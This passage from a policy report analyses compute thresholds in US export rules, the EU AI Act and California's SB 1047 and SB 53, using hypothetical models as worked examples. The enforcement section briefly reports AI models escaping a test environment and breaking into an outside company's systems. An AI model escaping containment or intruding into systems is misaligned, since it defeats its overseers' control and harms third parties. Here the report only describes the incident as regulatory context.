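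On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule's new control on the weights of "closed-weight" models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

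The BIS rule used the same threshold as Executive Order 14110, 10^26 operations, but imposed a much heavier duty. Developers would need permission before sending controlled weights abroad, whereas the order had only required reports. Developers who published their weights were exempt, even though publication gives everyone access to them. Export law generally does not restrict published information, which probably explains the exemption. The control had little immediate effect because no known model had passed the threshold when BIS released the rule.

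In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June 2026 that BIS had still not issued a replacement. The rule remained formally in place but unenforced until BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

### Objections to checking customers

Commerce asked for views on customer checks in September 2021, before AI training was part of the plan, and received 21 comments. Most commenters expected substantial costs. In response, BIS let each provider design procedures to suit its size and risks, and offered exemptions to providers that followed good security practices. It also did not require providers to verify national identification numbers, which it agreed would be too burdensome.

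Some commenters worried that the proposal would conflict with European and Californian privacy law. BIS answered that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, which is a weak answer given that the proposal would collect data on every customer, including Americans. Others doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to avoid them. The proposal required providers to plan for customers they could not verify, for example by refusing them an account, but this does little to stop customers whose false identities pass the checks.

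Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to providers based abroad, especially if Commerce used its proposed power to restrict the accounts of particular people or countries. BIS promised to weigh the competitive harm before restricting accounts. It also agreed that foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies should not count as American providers. That protected their business, but it may have given customers a way around the checks, at least where the subsidiary was not reselling its parent's services.

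Customers could also split a training run across providers. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers, the total would be 1.5 × 10^26, but each provider would see only half the threshold and might have no reason to report. Splitting makes training less efficient, because distant clusters exchange results more slowly and the chips spend more time idle. Identity records could help an investigator find the same owner at all three providers, but only if something had already raised suspicion. A lower reporting threshold would let the government add up the pieces itself, but it would also produce many more reports on harmless customers.

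### Rules in force and pending in late 2026

The duty to report foreign training runs lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The identification rules rest on the 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, but Commerce appears never to have finalized them. The customer checks that now apply come from export controls on chips.

A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 allows chips such as Nvidia's H200 to be approved for export to China case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. As one condition of approval, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

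In November 2026, BIS went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres must identify their end users, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so it combines hardware capacity with the location of the customer's headquarters and a limited use criterion.

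*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". In earlier US chip controls, a chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. If the new rule uses the same formula, 750 such chips reach the threshold, compared with 100,000 for the 2023 cluster test. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the new rule could cover customers far too small to train a leading model.

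BIS describes the new restriction as applying to overseas data centres, so it probably does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access. It has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but is not yet law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), whereas the 2024 proposal would have required reports on foreign training runs.

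## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption backed by designation

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI by its use, but one chapter places duties on developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. The developer can contest this presumption, whereas Executive Order 14110 gave developers no procedure for showing that a model above its compute threshold was harmless. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also add models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to the most capable group.

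### Articles 51 and 52 step by step

The first step is to decide whether a model is general-purpose, meaning it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and others can build it into many products. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market (the "provider") must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

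The second step picks out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, and open-source models get no exemption. The consolidated law, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 51*, gives two alternative routes into this group:

systemic risk = high-impact capabilities OR designation by the Commission

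High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training, because providers allocate the chips at that point. The provider can submit arguments against the classification with its notification. If it fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and impose a fine.

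A provider whose model the European Commission has designated on the basis of its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

### Annex XIII: designation below the number

The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what it must consider. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the text from a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, begins with the size of the model and its training. The full list has seven criteria:

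- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
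- the number of registered end users

The annex gives no weights or pass marks for its criteria. Even a model with 10,000 business users meets only one criterion, which doesn't by itself establish systemic risk. Dunlin, the invented model that breaks into networks but took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, could qualify through its benchmark results. The case for designating Wren, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has 60 million monthly users, would rest on its reach. The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

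Unlike the US order, the Act sets no lower compute threshold for biological models. The Commission can consider biological data when it designates a model, but it can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised protein model would probably fall outside the chapter.

Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes designation as a complement to the thresholds. This is sensible because the European Commission usually gets the test results or user figures it needs only after a model's release.

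### The negotiations of late 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on all foundation models. Spain, which chaired the negotiations among EU governments later that year, favoured a tiered approach with extra duties for the most powerful models.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had also lobbied against binding rules, which they feared would make it harder to compete with larger American rivals.

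The governments and the Parliament reached a deal in December 2023. The Spanish presidency's compromise kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The three governments had wanted self-regulation through codes of practice, but the codes became a way to comply with binding duties. A provider can show that it meets its duties by following an approved code, and a provider that refuses has to show this by other means.

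The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that the Act set the threshold at 10^25 to "capture the most advanced models" and that a handful of companies developed such models at the time. It does not explain why that exact figure was chosen. On the estimates given earlier, the threshold fell between GPT-4 and Claude 2, one of GPT-4's main competitors.

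The US order, signed less than six weeks before the deal, set a threshold ten times higher because it was aimed at the next generation of models, whereas the EU wanted duties for models that companies were already selling. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, on the assumptions used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about 14 million dollars. A well-funded start-up can afford that, so the EU threshold was likely to cover more than a handful of companies before long.

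### The July 2025 guidelines

The Act does not specify how large a model must be to count as general-purpose, or when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on its own duties. The Commission answered both questions in guidelines dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

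A model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because several of the models used to set it were academic research projects, which it did not want to cover. It based the final figure on eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

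The compute indicator can be wrong in either direction, so a model's classification depends on how general it actually is. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Kestrel, the hypothetical satellite-image model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, probably wouldn't count as general-purpose either, so its provider would never need to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

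A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead one third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

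The Commission chose a fraction because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. It expected few modifications to reach one third at first. Oddly, a company could add 3 × 10^26 FLOP to a model trained with 10^27 and stay under the indicator, even though that is thirty times the compute that triggers the presumption for a new model.

The rules also leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company openly releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company used only 22% as much compute as the first, so neither appears to have a duty to notify. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned about this kind of continued training in 2023. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if the model's abilities had changed enough, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of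 a significant change. It could also designate the model.

### How providers count compute

For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data later discarded | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
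| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Training a larger model from which the provider distils the new one |
| Any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Failed experiments, and training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers |

If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Industry lobbyists had wanted synthetic data left out of the count, partly because developers can't easily isolate the portion that ends up in the final training set. Developers don't need to isolate that portion if they count the discarded samples too.

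The treatment of distillation is more lenient. Suppose a provider trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses 10^24 to generate private training text with it, and trains a smaller model on that text with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from the larger one.

Providers can estimate the number of operations from the model's design or from chip use, and all operations count equally whatever their numerical precision. Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

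### A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP whose provider says it is weak

Suppose a provider plans to train Plover, a hypothetical language model with 220 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in late 2026. The formula 6ND gives 1.98 × 10^25 FLOP, which the provider reports as 2.0 × 10^25 because the Commission asks for two significant figures. Even if the true total were 30% lower, it would still exceed 10^25, so the provider can't rebut the presumption by disputing the count. It has to show that Plover will not match the most advanced models.

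Before training, the provider's best evidence is a forecast, which it makes by training several small versions of the model, measuring how their scores rise with compute and extrapolating to full size. It might predict a score of 40% on a difficult programming test where the leading models score 85%, with similar gaps in science and in tasks that require tools. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and methods, the context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and the tools they expect the model to use. The tools matter because a model that does badly alone may do much better with a search engine and a place to run code.

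Safeguards do not help a provider argue that its model lacks systemic risk. If Plover could write dangerous software but refused to, the Commission would still treat it as having systemic risk and would count the refusals only as a way of reducing that risk.

The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. In 2023, a model of Plover's size would have been close to GPT-4, and its provider would have had few grounds to contest the presumption. The rough projection given earlier puts the largest training runs at about 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026, fifty times Plover's compute. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and Plover's compute is only twice that threshold. With broad and consistent test results, the provider would have a good case, though it must produce arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption,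 and no published score guarantees success.

Plover's provider has to meet the systemic-risk duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission is inclined to reject, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The duties could apply again if further training raised Plover's scores substantially, because the provider would then have to notify the Commission again.

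### Whether to raise the number

A fixed threshold is a poor fit for a definition tied to the most advanced models. As training runs grow, more models pass 10^25 while remaining well behind the leading ones, and each of their providers has to comply or argue for an exemption. Erben and colleagues suggest that the threshold should single out only the ten to twenty most advanced models, which would probably require the Commission to keep raising it. They call for regular reviews and acknowledge that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

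The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments, keeps the threshold at 10^25. South Korea's law sets a higher threshold, and Brazil's drafters borrowed mainly from the EU's rules on how AI is used.

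Raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure in the US order, would spare providers like Plover's the paperwork. It would also remove the presumption for efficient models between 10^25 and 10^26, some of which may be very capable, and leave the Commission to find and designate them itself. That would be a lot of work for the evaluation unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people.

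### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2025, the duties have applied and the Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals. Its powers to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

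The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties, so the classification already affects what the office asks. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. In September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

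That warning followed incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Stan reported. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. The article also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

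The compute threshold can't determine whether the Act covers an escaped model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it only for research and remain outside the chapter. The guidelines narrow this exclusion in two ways. They treat internal use as a market release if it is essential to a product that the company provides to others, and they count a model's life as beginning when pre-training starts. An escaped model is therefore easiest to bring under the Act if the company had already released it, and hardest if the company never intended to release it.

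## California SB 1047: compute and training cost together

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that performed about as well. By August, amendments had removed the performance criterion and added a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million to train. A model that missed either the compute or the cost threshold was exempt from the bill's main duties.

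Those duties were much heavier than the reports that Executive Order 14110 required. The final text required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, publish a redacted copy, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It also barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which mainly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

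### How the definition changed

The bill's definition of a "covered model" changed at least five times in seven months. The table's dates, and its attribution of amendments to Wiener or the committees, come from the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Text (2024) | Who changed it | New models covered | Fine-tuned copies of covered models |
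|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener, on introduction | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", OR similar benchmark performance, OR similar general capability | Derivatives, however much fine-tuning they received |
| 20 March | Wiener | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", OR enough compute to match such a model on benchmarks | No change |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | "In 2024" removed from the compute condition | No change |
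| 5 June | Wiener | More than 10^26 operations AND more than 100 million dollars | No longer derivatives if fine-tuning took over 25% of the original compute |
| 20 June | Assembly privacy committee | Same, but an agency can reset the compute figure from 2027 | New covered models from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August | Assembly | Same | New covered models from 3 × 10^25 operations AND more than 10 million dollars |

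The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was the broadest. Its last condition covered a model that fell short on a particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability", so a developer could not avoid coverage through a poor result on one test. The bill left the definition of similar performance to industry best practices and standards bodies.

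Wiener's March amendments combined the two performance conditions. A model was now covered if it was trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. In effect, this compute threshold would fall as training methods improved. If the compute needed to reach the same scores halved each year, 1.25 × 10^25 operations would be enough to match the 2024 standard by 2027. The bill would then cover a model that cost about $17 million to train at $2 per chip-hour.

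The comparison would also have been hard to make, because no known model had passed 10^26 operations even by February 2025. A developer would have had to estimate the benchmark scores of a model that nobody had built.

The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) removed "in 2024" from the compute condition. With those words, the condition could have been read strictly as covering only training done that year. The performance condition kept the year as its standard for comparison. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May with the performance condition still in it.

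Wiener removed that condition on 5 June, once the bill had reached the Assembly, and added the cost threshold in the same amendments. The bill's campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, had already predicted that models above 10^26 operations, "and other models with similar capabilities", would cost over 100 million dollars. The June amendments turned this prediction, which better training methods or cheaper chips could have made false, into a legal condition.

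The 10-million-dollar figure for fine-tuning came last. *California Dreamin* (2024), by the law firm Foley, describes the July version of the bill as having only the operations figure, so the Assembly must have added the cost condition in August, when it amended the bill twice.

### The exemption for harmless models

Early versions also let a developer exempt a model before training by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability. One accepted reason was that the model would do no better than a plainly safe model the bill didn't cover. The California Legislature's text of 16 April renamed this certification a "limited duty exemption". It resembled the EU's rebuttable presumption, except that the developer decided whether its own model qualified.

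The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "catch-22", because a developer needed test results before training a model but could not test the model without training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for the June hearing, called the process confusing and argued that exempting some models made little sense if the bill assumed that all models above a certain size were risky. The committee removed the exemption.

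This solved the Chamber's problem by making the bill stricter. Training Kestrel, the invented satellite-image model, took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost about $278 million at $2 per chip-hour. Its developer might have used the exemption under the bill as it stood in May, but from 20 June the bill would have required it to meet all the duties. The bill no longer used capability to decide which models it covered, although developers would still have had to assess a model's capabilities before release.

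### Why the drafters joined compute and cost

Wiener's main promise to startups was that the bill would not apply to them. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that he stressed it covered only companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. A compute threshold alone could have brought startups under the bill if chips became cheaper, while a cost threshold alone would have covered smaller training runs if they became more expensive.

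The final text of SB 1047 valued compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company with its own data centre therefore could not avoid coverage by reporting low internal costs, and price changes during training did not affect whether a model was covered. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) described covered models as costing over 100 million dollars "to develop", but the bill counted only the cost of compute, not salaries, data or other expenses.

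The bill named no official price index and relied on the developer's own "reasonable" assessment of the market price, which left some room for argument near the cost threshold. Suppose a model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations, or about 73 million chip-hours, and cloud providers charged between 1.30 and 1.60 dollars per chip-hour. Training would cost between 95 and 117 million dollars.

From January 2026, the dollar figures would rise each year with California's consumer price index. The final bill let the Government Operations Agency change the compute figure, a power the Assembly privacy committee had earlier given to a new Frontier Model Division. The agency had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would remain in force.

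The committee wanted this power because it was unsure which way the threshold should move. It thought GPT-4 was unlikely to cause critical harm, but accepted that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. It also thought that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless and waste regulators' time. But the agency could change only the compute figure. The committee wrote that the cost threshold was "baked into the definition" and that only the Legislature could alter it.

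### What happens when compute gets cheaper

With a joint trigger, the higher of the two thresholds decides which models the bill covers:

effective threshold = the larger of the compute figure and the compute that 100 million dollars buys

The next table applies this rule at three prices, using the chip assumptions from the start of the report. It also shows what would have happened if the agency had raised or lowered the compute figure tenfold.

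| Price per chip-hour (dollars) | Effective threshold at 10^26 | If the agency chose 10^25 | If the agency chose 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 1.00 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 0.50 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 10^27 |

With the original figures, the cost condition matters only at prices below about 1.44 dollars, where the two thresholds coincide. At 50 cents, a developer could train a model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations for about 87 million dollars and have no duties. If inflation adjustments raised the cost threshold by 3% a year, it would reach about 116 million dollars after five adjustments, enough for 3.3 × 10^26 operations at 50 cents.

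The agency could therefore raise the threshold as far as the evidence and the board allowed, but it could hardly lower it. At 2 dollars, cutting the compute figure to 10^25 would have reduced the effective threshold by only 28%, and at 1 dollar it would have done nothing. The agency could not have dealt with the danger that the committee described, a harmful model trained with 10^25 operations. The committee acknowledged part of this, noting that the Legislature might need to act if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below 100 million dollars and such models proved dangerous.

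The bill's supporters saw the fixed cost figure as a selling point. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi correctly told readers that if they spent less than the bill's two cost thresholds, the law would not apply to them, apart from some whistleblower protections, and that changing this would take another law. But as computing became cheaper, more of the dangerous models the bill was meant to cover would have fallen below those thresholds.

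### Fine-tuning thresholds

The bill also set a threshold for when someone who fine-tunes a covered model becomes responsible for it. In the 5 June version, this was 25% of the original model's training compute, similar to the one-third that the European Commission chose a year later. The Assembly privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. If fine-tuning used less compute than that, the original developer remained responsible for taking care that modified copies did not cause critical harm.

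The committee doubted that a developer could do this. According to a leaked account, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's own guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to change a model's behaviour, which is about one part in 65 million. The committee still kept the high figure and left it to the new division to find a better one.

The later 10-million-dollar condition had no practical effect at 2024 prices. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about 42 million dollars, so the cost condition would have excluded someone only if the price fell below 48 cents. A startup that spent 15 million dollars on fine-tuning would have used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have covered it even though it spent more than Wiener's figure.

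The August wording also left a gap, probably by accident. It defined a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless its owner combined it with other software. A court might have avoided that result by pointing to the developer's separate duty to protect the original model against unsafe modification.

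### Opponents, Anthropic and the sponsors

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI startups, campaigned hard against the bill. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the thresholds were arbitrary, could shift and would burden startups. The fixed cost figure was a good answer to the concern about shifting thresholds for companies that stayed below it. It did not help startups that raised enough money to train a frontier model or that depended on a larger company's open model.

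Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, worried about being held responsible for what other people did with them. It argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case in *Fortune* in August 2024, warning that universities and small companies would suffer if large developers became more reluctant to share their models. Legal risk from models that strangers can modify gives developers a reason to keep them private, which would hurt startups that build on such models even though the bill never applies to those startups.

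The sponsors and the committee had already dealt with one of the open-model community's complaints, which was about the shutdown duty that critics called a kill switch. The June amendments limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable a model on someone else's computer. Developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from modified copies. The critics had the better argument about that requirement, because it takes little fine-tuning to change a model.

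The trade group Chamber of Progress claimed that the bill favoured the largest existing models, and products built on them, over new competitors. This is a weak objection to the final trigger, because a competitor could spend up to 100 million dollars training its own model without taking on any of the developer duties.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that Congress should make such rules and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. He said he would support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and the state had a responsibility to act in the meantime.

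Anthropic's suggestions were mostly about enforcement. In a July letter, it asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division and to punish companies when poor precautions led to harm, instead of letting officials enforce detailed rules before any harm occurred. The final bill did not include the division, and it required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" required by the June version. It also made the quality of a company's safety protocol a factor in judging whether the company had taken reasonable care. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though parts of it remained "concerning or ambiguous".

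The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Encode Justice argued that the bill would not burden anyone's current products, because models of this size did not yet publicly exist and would cost at least $100 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the bill would help level the playing field for academics and startups. This probably referred to CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill proposed, since a size threshold spares small developers a burden but does not give them computing power.

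### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that it might have to act without Congress, but he objected mainly to the criteria for which models the bill covered.

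Newsom argued that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The bill did leave such models out. It would have placed no duties on the developer of Dunlin, the invented network-breaking model that took 8 × 10^24 operations, and no official could have designated the model as covered. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the bill had no lower threshold for biological models. Only its whistleblower protections extended to smaller models, so an employee could still have warned the attorney general about one.

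This argument supports adding smaller models to the bill, but it is a poor reason to exempt large ones entirely. The February version would have covered at least some smaller models based on their performance, though probably not narrow, specialised ones, because it measured general ability. Wiener dropped that condition and promised startups a cost threshold instead. Restoring broader coverage would have meant going back on at least part of that promise.

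Supporters doubted Newsom's stated reason for the veto. Thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* points out that Newsom had warned weeks earlier of the bill's "chilling effect", then rejected it for covering too few models. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers low for new companies, and blamed lobbyists for the veto. Michael Cohen suggested that the Legislature could have started with large models and extended the law later. This inconsistency doesn't establish Newsom's motive, since he may simply have thought that the bill would do more harm than good.

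Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The California Chamber of Commerce had made much the same argument in June. This complaint misdescribes most of the duties, which applied to the company that trained the model and concerned critical harm. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. The complaint is fairer for a model like Kestrel, which was large but harmless and could not avoid the duties after the committee removed the exemption.

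A trigger based on use would also have done little about the harms the bill targeted. As thezvi argued, a rule about approved uses will not stop an attacker who has downloaded a model that can help attack a power grid. Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's reasoning as sincere, warned that use-based rules could themselves be a heavy burden. He pointed out that would-be California state contractors already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

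In the message, Newsom also criticized the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He did not mention the annual reset, which required the agency to consider scientific literature and the compute behind models found likely to cause critical harm. Still, the reset did little to address his criticism, because the agency could not lower the cost threshold or restore a capability criterion.

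The Legislature did not override the veto. Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, to study the risks of leading models, and their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In 2025 Wiener wrote SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the training cost criterion with company revenue.

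## California SB 53: compute and company revenue

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires developers of very large models to publish information about them and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Developers have light duties if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and heavier ones if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California was the first to use this revenue test, which New York later adopted.

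### The expert report's four kinds of threshold

Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. It released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues divide thresholds into four kinds.

| Kind | Example for AI | Example from another field | Their assessment |
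|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees keep fewer injury records | Generic measures are generally undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Compute should not stand alone |
| Model | Score at finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but experts have not settled which tests to trust |
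| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly EU users face extra rules | Promising, but developers often lack the data |

Their case against developer thresholds rests partly on headcount. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have few employees, and China's DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build an influential model. They also point out that compute needs differ greatly between text, image and other models, and that compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. They still think compute might be the best measure of the resources used to build a model, because dollar cost and dataset size are harder to compare between developers. The difficulty of comparing dollar costs counts against the $100 million training cost test in SB 1047.

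Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to choose criteria based on the law's purpose. They suggested company size for protecting startups, test results for preventing misuse, and impact for preventing large-scale disruption. They cited the EU's Annex XIII as an example of using several criteria, but did not recommend a particular combination. They wanted governments to be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its value.

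The draft drew more than 60 responses. Respondents agreed that thresholds must adapt but disagreed about how useful compute is. In its comments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) preferred combining compute with other metrics over basing thresholds on the developer.

### The two tiers

The definitions in the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, build on one another:

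frontier model = foundation model AND more than 10^26 operations

large frontier developer = frontier developer AND more than 500 million dollars in revenue

Under SB 53, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. Kestrel, the hypothetical satellite-image model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, would probably not qualify, although SB 1047 would have covered it.

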